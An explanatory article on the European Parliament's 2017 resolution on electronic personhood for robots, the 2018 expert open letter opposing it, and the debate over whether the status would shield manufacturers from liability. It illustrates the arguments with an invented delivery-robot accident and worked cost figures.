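# Electronic persons and liability for robots: the European Parliament's 2017 proposal and its critics

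## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017

Electronic personality is a proposed legal status under which a robot would itself be legally liable for the damage it causes. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber, adopted a resolution on the civil law of robotics. It asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study several ways of handling harm from autonomous robots. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". Critics opposed the idea, most visibly in an open letter of April 2018, and several said it would free manufacturers from responsibility.

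### Legal persons and kinds of liability

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as holding rights or duties, including human beings and companies. Many lawyers use the term only for companies and call human beings "natural persons", but here it covers both. A company can own a building, sign a contract and lose a lawsuit, and it owes its own debts, which its shareholders normally don't have to pay. Companies have this status even though nobody thinks they have minds or feelings, because legal personality is a tool for deciding who owns what and who owes what. Robots are not legal persons at present, and the law treats them as property.

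Suppose a courier company's delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian on a city pavement, breaking her wrist and smashing her phone. Under fault liability, she has to show that someone acted carelessly or wrongly, for instance that the company sent the robot out with a camera it knew to be faulty. If everybody took proper care, she gets nothing. If the law made the company strictly liable, taking care would be no defence, and she would have to prove only her injury and that the robot caused it.

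Product liability is the producer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. Under the 1985 EU directive, which was still in force in 2017, the pedestrian would have to prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She would not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, so this is a form of strict liability, but the defect can be hard to prove.

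In a variation of this case, the camera and everything else worked, but over months on the street the robot had adjusted its own route-finding in a way no engineer chose. It had come to pass very close to doorways, and the pedestrian was stepping out of one.

### The Parliament's reasoning

Cases of this second sort worried the Parliament. Members gave their reasons in the recitals, the lettered paragraphs at the head of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). They defined a robot's autonomy as its capacity to decide and act without outside control, and described this autonomy as purely technological. In recital AB, they argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be regarded as a simple tool of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user. Existing rules work where a victim can trace the harm to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided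 it (recital AD). The pedestrian can do that with the faulty camera but probably not with the doorway habit. Members concluded in recital AF that in such cases the traditional rules would fail to identify anyone who had to pay.

Parliament did not expect product liability law to be sufficient either. It read the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects, with the burden of proof on the victim (recital AH), and doubted that the directive would be adequate for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably as a result (recital AI). It raised a similar concern about contract law, because a machine might choose the other party and negotiate the terms (recital AG).

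This argument is incomplete because strict liability does not require foresight. Members conceded in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and in recital AE that product liability and the rules on users' harmful conduct already apply to robots. If the courier company is liable for every collision its robot causes, the pedestrian can sue the company regardless of how the robot acquired its habit. Where national law has no such rule, a legislature can write one. The recitals therefore make a fair case that fault liability does not cover every case and that defects may be hard to prove. However, they do not establish that no human being or company could be held liable for the harm, which an argument for electronic persons would need to show.

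### A request that bound nobody

The Parliament adopted the resolution under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons, according to the Parliament's press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017). Such a resolution imposes no duties on robot makers and gives victims no legal claims. If the Commission had agreed, its proposal would still have had to go through the ordinary legislative process.

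What members requested was a directive, a type of EU law that member states carry out through their own legislation, and they set out its content in an annex. There the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance, which producers might have to take out, and a fund to pay victims where no insurance applied. Electronic persons do not appear in those recommendations. They appear in paragraph 59, a list of solutions whose implications the Commission was to examine when it assessed the impact of a future law. The list has six entries:

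- **(a)** Compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot. Producers or owners would have to buy cover, as car owners do, and the pedestrian's claim would go to an insurer.
- **(b)** A compensation fund, meaning money set aside in advance for victims, with some further purpose besides paying for uninsured damage.
- **(c)** Limited liability, that is, a cap on what a party can owe, for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a compensation fund, and likewise for those who jointly take out insurance.
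- **(d)** A choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single payment at market launch and payments over the robot's lifetime.
- **(e)** A registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how far the fund's liability for property damage went.
- **(f)** A specific legal status for robots "in the long run". Under it the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, could count as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots take autonomous decisions or deal with third parties on their own.

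Only (c) would directly reduce the manufacturer's liability, and it does not depend on (f). A legislature could cap that liability without making any robot a person, or create electronic persons without changing the manufacturer's liability. Members did not specify in 59(f) whether anyone else would remain liable alongside the robot, and much of the later dispute arose from that omission.

Two other paragraphs qualify the list. In paragraph 52, members insisted that, except in cases of property damage, a future law should not reduce a victim's compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A cap like the one in (c) would therefore be easier to defend for damage to the pedestrian's phone than for the injury to her wrist. In paragraph 56, they wrote that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, "at least at the present stage".

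### From the 2016 draft to the adopted text

The resolution began as a draft by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group, who wrote the report for the Legal Affairs Committee as the Parliament's rapporteur. The committee had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and she published her draft on 31 May 2016. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, went much further than the Parliament eventually did. She called for new rules on how a machine could itself be responsible, "partly or entirely", for what it does, and called the question of robots' legal status increasingly urgent. In the adopted recital, members asked only whether the ordinary rules were sufficient, and they wrote about the liability of the "various actors" around the robot.

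The most important change concerns autonomy. In paragraph 28 of her draft, Delvaux proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". In the accident, the manufacturer and the courier company would therefore owe less the more the delivery robot had taught itself. Either the robot would pay the rest, from money somebody had given it, or the pedestrian would bear the loss herself. On that reading, the draft could have created a liability shield, an arrangement that keeps victims' claims from reaching the people or companies behind a harm, even without its clause on electronic persons.

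By contrast, paragraph 56 of the adopted text gives a robot's trainer more responsibility the more autonomous the robot is and the longer its training. Members did not say who the trainer is. It could be the manufacturer, which trained the robot before sale, or the courier company, on whose routes it kept learning. Members also kept Delvaux's warning against confusing skills that come from training with skills that come from self-learning alone, and it is unclear which kind the doorway habit is.

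The change to strict liability was worse for victims. Paragraph 27 of Delvaux's draft had made strict liability the rule, requiring proof only of the damage and the causal link. The European Parliament instead asked the Commission to choose, after an in-depth evaluation, between strict liability and what it called a risk management approach, which places liability on the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences. The draft's general rule was therefore better for victims than Parliament's text, but its reduction of liability for a robot's autonomy was worse for them.

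The clause on electronic persons was also narrowed. Paragraph 31(f) of the draft would have given them "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for damage. The final version keeps that duty but drops the mention of rights and adds "in the long run". Delvaux had also suggested that a fund might receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, which would in effect have given robots an income. The final version omits this, leaving a "not only" in option (b) with no "but also" to follow it. Electronic persons would therefore have a duty to pay for damage, but the text doesn't say where their money would come from.

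In committee, members added the new paragraph 56 and the words "in the long run". Both appear in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the version that the Legal Affairs Committee approved on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. That version also had a seventh option, (g), an instrument through which consumers could collectively claim compensation from the manufacturers of malfunctioning machines. It was the only option directed at manufacturers alone. The text the full Parliament adopted a month later omitted it but kept the option on electronic persons.

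### The debate and the vote

Before the vote, some members of the Parliament were already arguing that electronic personality would let manufacturers escape liability. The European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), Hungarian for "Civil law rules on robotics (debate)", is the verbatim record of the debate on 15 February. Gilles Lebreton, speaking for the Europe of Nations and Freedom group, wanted the report to go no further than compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. He said electronic personality would relieve manufacturers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, did not want a car to acquire legal personality and its manufacturer to go free. Marijana Petir of Croatia argued that the status would amount to giving up the responsibility of producers or owners. None of the three explained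 how a manufacturer's existing liability would legally end.

Other opponents had different reasons. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, complained that both strict liability and electronic personality would shift all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers and leave the people who use robots passive. Jiří Pospíšil of the Czech Republic pointed out that European law had recognized natural and legal persons for two thousand years, and thought adding a third kind was too large a step without much longer discussion. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, defended the report by reminding Gericke that companies have legal personality too. Petir and Gericke both asked colleagues to vote for amendments against the status, but Parliament kept the committee's wording of 59(f).

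Carlos Moedas, who answered for the Commission, promised no legislation. He told members that EU safety and data protection rules already applied to robots, and that the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. He wanted wider consultation before deciding whether a new law was necessary, and he did not address electronic persons.

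The Parliament's own publications give two results for the vote. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in its public database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. The press release gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, both in the Parliament's French version and in the English text that EU Reporter carried that day. The second count is the one to use, because Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* has the same three figures and DW also reported 396 to 123, while no other source matches the Observatory's count. Agence Europe quoted Delvaux's complaint that a "coalition of the right" had refused an open debate, after amendments removed, among other things, her call to discuss a basic income.

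### What Delvaux said the status was for

Delvaux never presented electronic persons as her main proposal. When Weng asked her in *A European perspective on robot law* (2016) why robots might need a new legal status, she asked in return whether the owner should still be liable for damage caused by a smart robot. She said electronic personality was a possible answer, but for "a second step", after lawmakers had dealt with self-driving cars and drones. Opening the plenary debate, she told members that there was no question of equating robots with human beings. She named strict liability and risk management as the two options for civil liability and did not include electronic persons.

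She gave her fullest explanation in an interview of 19 April 2018, Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She said the status would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies" and that its purpose was to raise a fund for victims where a robot's autonomy meant that nobody could be held liable. She credited the idea to several experts and named two, Andrea Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa and Alain Bensoussan, a Paris technology lawyer. Bertolini has also defended a functional kind of robot personality in his scholarly work.

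In Delvaux's account, the electronic person is a last resort. The pedestrian would turn to the robot's fund only if neither the courier company nor the manufacturer was liable. The adopted clause has no such condition. Under 59(f) the robot would be responsible for "any damage", including damage a company would otherwise have to pay for. Delvaux gave her account fourteen months after the vote, when the controversy was well under way, and in 2016 she had asked Weng whether owners should remain liable at all. Her account is good evidence of how she understood the idea by 2018, but it doesn't change what the adopted text covers.

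She told Leaders League that she preferred the risk management approach, under which whoever was best placed to prevent the harm should pay. For the doorway habit, that might be the manufacturer, if it could have limited what the robot learned, or the courier company, if its staff had seen the near misses. She also wanted mandatory insurance. She attributed some of the criticism of electronic persons to a misunderstanding, since people had thought that robots would be treated like human beings. She reported a separate objection from consumer associations and experts, who feared that companies would no longer be accountable for what their products did and might be tempted to take bigger risks.

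## The 2018 open letter and the claim that makers would escape liability

### Nevejans's study for the Parliament

The Parliament had expert advice against electronic persons before it voted. Its Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois in France, to study Delvaux's draft, and she finished the study in October 2016. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016) called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". The Parliament kept the option anyway, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out.

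Her main argument is that electronic personhood would be either pointless or impossible. A company, she wrote, can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the delivery robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that adds nothing. If nobody does, the robot itself has to act in law, which a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own cannot do.

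The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Companies also have people behind them, and they are useful because their money and debts are separate from those of their owners. An electronic person could be useful in the same way if somebody put money into it. A legal person also doesn't need a will of its own to owe something. A baby can inherit a house and owe the tax on it, while a parent or guardian deals with the paperwork. Nevejans did show that an electronic person would need a human representative, and that its supporters would have to explain what it achieves that a simpler arrangement would not.

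She thought that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would be a simpler and far more effective way to pay victims, which was the main purpose. Delvaux's draft already included both. Under Nevejans's scheme, the designer or producer would pay for harm from the robot's design or production, such as an error in an algorithm, and the user or owner would pay for harm that arose in use or while the robot was still learning. If a robot had been hired out to so many shops that nobody could tell who had taught it what, the rental company would pay. The pedestrian would probably claim against the courier company for the doorway habit. Nevejans wrote that only a "physical person" should be liable, although a robot's producer or owner will usually be a company.

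She also worried about rights, and asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. That objection fits the 2016 draft better than the adopted clause, which no longer mentions rights. Her chapter on liability did not argue that makers, meaning manufacturers, designers and programmers, would escape it. She even found "many ideas to explore" in the paragraph of the draft that reduced other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew, though she worried that judges unfamiliar with the technology might struggle to apply it.

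### An early warning about moral hazard

Some members of the Parliament objected in the February 2017 debate that makers would escape liability. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups, made the objection more fully that May in its opinion on artificial intelligence (*Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017, in the Polish text). The committee adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

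Its members opposed every form of legal personality for robots and AI systems because of moral hazard: someone who does not bear a risk has less reason to reduce it. They argued that liability law prevents harm as well as compensating for it, and that the preventive effect could disappear once the risk of liability passed from the producer to the robot. Suppose the manufacturer could fix the doorway habit in its delivery robots with a €200,000 update, and that accidents without the update would lead to €500,000 in compensation. A manufacturer that has to pay the compensation will make the update. If the robots owe the money instead, and the manufacturer doesn't have to fill their funds, it would spend €200,000 on the update and save nothing. In a later English position paper, the European Economic and Social Committee (2019) warned that legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial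 effect of liability law".

The argument holds only if liability moves away from the manufacturer, and paragraph 59(f) does not settle whether it would. The argument also applies in part to Nevejans's preferred solution, since a manufacturer with full insurance and a flat premium has little reason to pay for the update either. The committee's case for rejecting the comparison with companies was weaker. It reasoned that a natural person is always ultimately responsible behind a company's limited liability, but shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and a company can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

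### The letter and its signatories

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics. Nevejans (2018) warned colleagues in a call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She told them that the Parliament had proposed adopting this status, but in paragraph 59(f) the Parliament had only asked the Commission to examine the idea.

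Delcker (2018) counted 156 experts from 14 European countries who had signed the open letter in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, a Politico article published on 11 April. By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on RENFORCE Blog, which is written by legal researchers at Utrecht University.

The signatories described themselves as experts in AI and robotics, industry leaders, lawyers, ethicists and health professionals. They included Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, and the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis. In such a mixed group, the signatories may not all have held every view in the letter. The legal scholar who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post signed after a seminar in Utrecht, having concluded that paragraph 59(f) "should have been more cautiously drafted", a much milder criticism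 than the letter's.

### The case against electronic persons

UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter in full. According to the signatories, the case for electronic persons depended on the false claim that liability for damage by autonomous, self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. In recital AF, the Parliament claimed only that the traditional rules would fail to identify who had to pay.

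The signatories did not show how a victim would prove her case, and Nevejans had conceded in 2016 that the cause could be hard to establish when a robot teaches itself. At the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning suggested that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in a robot's actions. That may well be true of the accident, because the robot's records could show that it picked up the doorway habit on the courier company's routes. But under fault liability, the pedestrian would have to prove that somebody at the company had been careless. The signatories were right that a robot's learning does not make liability impossible, but they did not mention the best reason, which is that lawmakers can choose strict liability.

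They also rejected three models for a robot's legal status. If it were modelled on the status of human beings, they argued, robots would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. But legal personality does not bring human rights with it. Companies are legal persons, and they cannot marry, vote or claim a right to life. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish persons whose rights rest on facts about their nature, such as human dignity, from persons that the law creates as a device, such as companies. The electronic person that Delvaux described is of the second kind and would have only the rights that a legislature gave it. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the signatories' argument was also circular, since it amounted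 to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. Euronews nevertheless used the argument as the headline of Cuddy's report on the letter, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*.

The signatories rejected the company model because human beings represent and direct a company, but not, they wrote, a robot. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that robots are much less autonomous than the Parliament supposed. If they are, then people do direct them, and the courier company is the obvious candidate to represent its robot. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would always remain a machine with a human backing it.

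The last model was the trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are complex, need specialists and would not solve the question of liability. These are fair points, because a trust settles who manages the money but not who owes it. They also objected that a trust would still need a human trustee, who would ultimately be responsible for the robot. This objection is hard to reconcile with their reason for rejecting the company model, which was that a robot has no human behind it.

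Even if all these objections succeeded, they would not prove the signatories' conclusion that no model of legal personality is appropriate for a robot. The Parliament had asked about a "specific legal status", and legislatures can design new kinds of legal person. Some have done so for rivers. Alexander and colleagues explain that the legal person in these cases is really an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries raised the more practical question of whether the EU has the power to make robots legal persons.

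### Who said that makers would escape

The signatories did not argue that electronic persons would free makers from liability, either in UP Magazine's full text or in the English passages that Gizmodo and Euronews quoted. Cuddy quotes a sentence, missing from UP Magazine's version, that calls the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", but that sentence isn't about makers either.

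The claim that manufacturers would escape liability comes from interviews. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield who had signed the letter, called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Gizmodo then wrote that the 156 experts had signed partly because they feared manufacturers and owners would escape liability. Delcker also reported that the signatories considered the EU's existing civil law rules sufficient, but in UP Magazine's text they ask the EU to create a new framework.

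Nevejans's prediction would come true only if a law made the robot the only party liable, which paragraph 59(f) does not require. Unless lawmakers amended the 1985 directive, the pedestrian could still have sued the manufacturer over a defect, and in recital M the European Parliament wrote that developers must be prepared to accept legal liability. However, the clause did not guarantee that the manufacturer would remain liable, so the fear was reasonable even though "erase" was too strong. Neither Nevejans nor Sharkey explained in the article how the liability would end, though Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had published an argument about robots as liability shields in 2017. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who had not signed, made the more cautious point to Gizmodo that the status would set the wrong incentives for manufacturers.

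Sharkey's claim about motives has less support. Delcker reported that some manufacturers favoured the change but did not name any, and the one outside supporter quoted in the article is Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan. Some industry leaders also signed the open letter against it.

Delvaux did not directly answer the charge about manufacturers. She told Delcker that she was not sure electronic personality was a good idea, but was "more and more convinced" that existing law could not deal with self-learning machines, and wanted all options considered. Her main goal had been to start a public debate, which might end in rejecting the idea. She came closer to an answer in an interview with EU Reporter, where she called the status "not for tomorrow" and, asked who should be responsible in the meantime, said that under strict liability the manufacturer should pay because it was best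 placed to limit the damage. It is unclear whether she thought the manufacturer should still pay once electronic persons existed.

### Robots' abilities in 2018 and now

The signatories' technical argument has aged the most. In the passage that Gizmodo quoted, they blamed the Parliament's position on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of robots, on a poor grasp of how machines learn, and on science fiction. They had some grounds for this in 2018. Delcker noted that the best systems could recognise images or play the board game Go, but that each could do little else. Sharkey complained that Sophia, a humanoid show robot with Saudi citizenship, was giving lawmakers the wrong idea of what robots could do. Even then, the criticism did not fully apply to the adopted clause, because members had postponed electronic persons to "the long run".

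AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, and Alexander and colleagues describe today's systems as more autonomous and more unpredictable than ever. Most of these agents are software, whereas the Parliament was concerned with robots that have bodies, but a victim of either has to find out whose mistake, if anyone's, led to an action that no person chose or reviewed. Saying that such machines don't exist is therefore no longer a good reply to the Parliament. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, rejected legal personality for robots for at least the next 10 to 15 years, and most of the first 10 have passed.

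Other objections do not depend on what machines can do. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, argued that responsibility requires freedom, and that freedom is more than autonomy. On that view, a more capable machine is no closer to being a person. Darling pointed out to Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, and nobody holds the cat legally responsible. The law can make an animal's owner pay, however clever the animal is. The Economic and Social Committee's argument about moral hazard has become stronger, because the safety of an agent that works for hours without supervision depends more on what its maker built into it.

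## How an electronic person could shift liability, step by step

Nevejans and Sharkey said that electronic personality would free manufacturers from liability, but neither explained how. Making a robot a legal person does not by itself remove anyone else's liability. Whether the pedestrian would lose out depends on whom she could sue, how much money that defendant had, whether she could also recover money from the people behind it, and whether the manufacturer would still save money by preventing accidents.

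### Whom the victim could sue

Paragraph 59(f) leaves open whether the robot would replace the courier company and the manufacturer as a defendant or join them. Adding a legal person does not normally release the others from liability. If a careless human courier had knocked her down, she could usually still sue his employer, even though the courier is a legal person too. The companies would be shielded only if a second rule made the robot alone liable.

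Critics expected makers to get that second rule, or something close to it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in 2017 that people would exploit electronic personality to insulate themselves from liability, and would design robots for the activities with the highest legal risk. In *Robot Liability* (2018), Wagner wrote that personality would protect manufacturers and users much as companies protect their shareholders and managers. He thought this would push the cost of accidents onto victims and destroy any incentive to take care. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Chesterman thought the gaps in existing liability law were often overstated. He argued that personality would move responsibility away from the people and companies that bear it now, and give them a reason to transfer risks to the robot.

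The comparison with companies is only partly right. Company law protects shareholders from having to pay the company's debts, but it doesn't protect suppliers in the same way. A manufacturer that sells a lorry with bad brakes to a haulage company is still liable for the brakes, even though the haulage company is a legal person. Making a robot an electronic person would therefore shield its manufacturer if the law treated the manufacturer like a shareholder, but not if it treated the manufacturer like a supplier. Manufacturers would have good reason to lobby to be treated like shareholders.

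Sometimes there may be nobody else to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest a court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or shut down its software. They considered the simpler idea of requiring a responsible owner for every AI system, but thought it would fail when the owner died or hid behind anonymous companies.

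The liability-shield objection is weak for agents like this, because the victim doesn't lose a known defendant when the agent becomes a legal person. Legal personality doesn't help the pedestrian much, though, since she knows which courier company sent out the robot.

### What the robot could pay

A claim against a defendant without money is worth nothing. The Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group thought that existing people or companies could generally answer for the risks behind the harm, even when the technology was fully autonomous. Where they could not, it preferred new laws directed at individuals.

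The experts accepted that a legislature could create a legal person with duties and no rights. But damages are paid from the defendant's property, so such a person would be of no practical use without assets. Somebody would have to assign funds to it, which "would amount to putting a cap on liability".

The experts' example is a fully autonomous car that is liable in place of its operator. Its victims receive compensation only if someone pays for insurance or gives the car assets, and the experts asked who would do so. If the money runs short, the victims have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the car can pay as much as victims would receive under existing rules, its legal personality is "a mere formality". Chesterman used the same phrase for a robot whose debts a central fund would pay, an arrangement he compared to compulsory insurance.

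Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that a robot's money would last. The law could require its creators to put funds in an account at the start, but the money could run out, and then nobody could collect. Courts can take other measures against an insolvent human being, including prison, but these would be unavailable or pointless against a robot. They also warned of the reverse problem, a legal person such as the United Nations that has plenty of money but that nobody can effectively sue.

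One answer to the charge of formality is that a single defendant would make claims easier. Bertolini, one of the two experts whom Delvaux credited with the idea of electronic personality, set out the conditions for it in a study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020). He rejected the idea that machines deserve rights or can themselves be responsible. But he thought that personality might still be useful for particular kinds of system, as it is for companies, for instance when so many parties contribute to a product that nobody can separate their shares of the blame.

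In 2021 he and Francesca Episcopo criticised the Expert Group for ruling out personality in general terms. In their design, the electronic person would be listed on a public register and have minimum capital and possibly insurance. Every claim would go to it. The companies that built and operated the robot could hold shares in it, receiving its income and bearing its liabilities in proportion to their shares. The pedestrian could then sue the robot over the doorway habit without having to work out whether the manufacturer, the courier company or a software supplier was to blame.

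Wagner, otherwise a critic, made an exception for robots that users could assemble from separately sold hardware and software, or whose safety features they could alter. He thought it unacceptable to make the victim find out which part had failed. The victim could instead claim against an electronic person as a "one-stop shop", and its insurers would recover the money from whoever was responsible. As long as manufacturers sold robots as closed packages, he wanted lawmakers to concentrate on product liability, which leaves the manufacturer liable.

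However, lawmakers can give the victim a single defendant without creating a new person. The Expert Group proposed a rule for companies that jointly supply the parts of one system. If the victim could show that at least one part had caused the damage in a way that made somebody liable, but not which part, she could claim the whole sum from any of the companies. Bertolini also preferred other legal tools to personhood for most, if not all, existing robot applications. His main proposal was strict liability for the party best able to control and manage the risk.

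Under his version of personality, the manufacturer would pay through its stake in the robot. But one reason he gave for using personality was to "separate assets and limit responsibility". A victim could therefore probably recover no more than the robot's capital and insurance, unless the law also kept the manufacturer liable for the rest.

### Reaching the people behind the robot

If the robot's money ran out, the pedestrian could ask for veil piercing, in which a court holds those behind a legal person liable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant used the International Tin Council to show how this can fail. The Council was an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. It ran up debts, the price of tin collapsed, and it became insolvent.

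The creditors could not sue the Council in the English courts, and it had nothing to pay them with anyway, so they tried to recover their money from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them. Their contracts were with the Council, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made its members liable for its debts. Earlier cases gave the judges no guidance, because the Council was such an unusual kind of legal person. After the ruling, the creditors would be paid only if the states chose to pay them.

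Courts have sometimes been more flexible. In 1926 a tribunal set up by Britain and the United States ruled on a claim concerning the Cayuga, an indigenous nation that was a legal person in New York but not in international law. The arbitrators dealt with its individual members instead, which they could do because the treaty behind the case required them to apply principles of fairness. Judges without such an instruction may be unable to do the same, and they rarely pierce the veil even where the law allows it.

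A company has people who direct it, but an advanced robot might act for years without instructions from anyone. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant asked who would represent it in court, and worried about robots that violated people's rights and were accountable to nobody. This danger is separate from the liability shield, because it can arise even when no maker is using the robot to avoid liability. It is remote for the delivery robot, since the courier company sends the robot out every morning and keeps the fees.

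The Tin Council case is a warning, but it doesn't prove that electronic persons must leave victims unpaid. The Council's creditors lost because nobody had written a rule about the members' liability. A legislature that created electronic persons could write one, for instance that the manufacturer pays whatever the robot cannot. Even Bryson, Diamantis and Grant allowed that very careful planning might make robots accountable. The pedestrian was only stepping out of a doorway, so she would need such a rule more than the Tin Council's creditors, who had chosen to do business with the Council and could have asked the states for guarantees.

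Without such a rule, she would depend on the courts. The Expert Group expected victims to try "piercing the electronic veil", because creditors had done the same with companies. Chesterman agreed that courts or lawmakers could develop veil piercing for AI systems. But he added that if a human could manipulate a system to escape liability, perhaps the system should not be a separate person. In *Robot as Legal Person*, Avila Negri (2021) complained that supporters of electronic personality borrowed the company model without considering the problems it had already caused.

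One of those problems, the phoenix company, could be worse with software. Some owners close a company that has large debts and carry on the same business through a new one. Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI agent could escape a penalty in a similar way, by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. They conclude that any system of accountability must make changing identity difficult for AI agents, as it already is for humans. A registration number on a delivery robot would help only if it also tied the software to the robot's debts.

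### What the maker gains from taking care

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a more serious accident with the delivery robot would cost a pedestrian €1,000,000 in care and lost earnings. The probability of such an accident over the robot's working life is 2%, and a €5,000 sensor would cut it to 1%. If the manufacturer is liable for the full loss, it can expect to pay €20,000 without the sensor and €10,000 with it. The manufacturer therefore fits the sensor, because spending €5,000 saves it €10,000 in expected payments.

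Now suppose that only the robot is liable, and only up to the €200,000 in its fund, which the manufacturer must refill after an accident. The manufacturer's expected payments are €4,000 without the sensor and €2,000 with it. The sensor costs €5,000 and would save only €2,000, so the manufacturer leaves it out. If the accident happens, €800,000 of the pedestrian's loss goes uncompensated. The sensor would save the manufacturer more than it costs only if the fund were larger than €500,000.

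The table compares these two arrangements with three others. It assumes that the manufacturer pays for any insurance and can pay what it owes, and that a risk-based premium equals the insurer's expected payments.

| Arrangement | Expected saving from the sensor | Does the manufacturer fit it? | The pedestrian receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer liable in full | €10,000 | Yes | €1,000,000 |
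| Only the robot liable, with a €200,000 fund | €2,000 | No | €200,000 |
| Full insurance, premium based on risk | €10,000 | Yes | €1,000,000 |
| Full insurance, flat premium | €0 | No | €1,000,000 |
| Robot liable for the first €200,000, manufacturer for the rest and for refilling the fund | €10,000 | Yes | €1,000,000 |

In the last row, the electronic person has no liability shield, so the manufacturer has the same reason to fit the sensor as it would if the robot were not a person. With the flat premium, the pedestrian is fully compensated, but the accident remains twice as likely as it would be with the sensor. The figures leave out safety regulation and the fear of losing customers, which would give the manufacturer further reasons to fit the sensor.

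Insurance can therefore replace the manufacturer's liability only if the premium falls when the robot becomes safer. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues for such premiums, tied to safety standards and certification, comparing them to car insurers' discounts for safe driving. To set them, insurers must know how much the sensor reduces the risk. Bertolini and Episcopo warned that the risks of a new technology may be too hard to calculate, and suggested compensation funds for such cases. A fund with a fixed contribution would pay the pedestrian, but like the flat premium, it would give the manufacturer no reason to fit the sensor.

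Compulsory insurance can also have a cap. Wagner considered insurance a more efficient way to pay victims than giving the robot its own fund, but if the law required only a minimum amount of cover, manufacturers and users would still owe nothing above that amount. He wrote that there might be good arguments for limiting what they owe, but that lawmakers should then impose the limit openly rather than by creating an electronic person. This seems right, since a legislature that wants to cap the manufacturer's liability at €200,000 can say so and defend the figure.

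It also matters who pays into the fund. If the courier company does, the manufacturer gains nothing from the sensor unless the courier company will pay more for a safer robot. Wagner thought manufacturers should bear more of the cost of accidents, because they determine how a whole fleet behaves and may be the only ones who can prevent accidents. In *Robot, Inc* (2019), he expected robots to call into question how the law divides responsibility between manufacturers and suppliers on one side and owners, operators and users on the other. The Expert Group was less worried about who paid, at least for insurance, because a manufacturer would pass the cost on to owners through the price.

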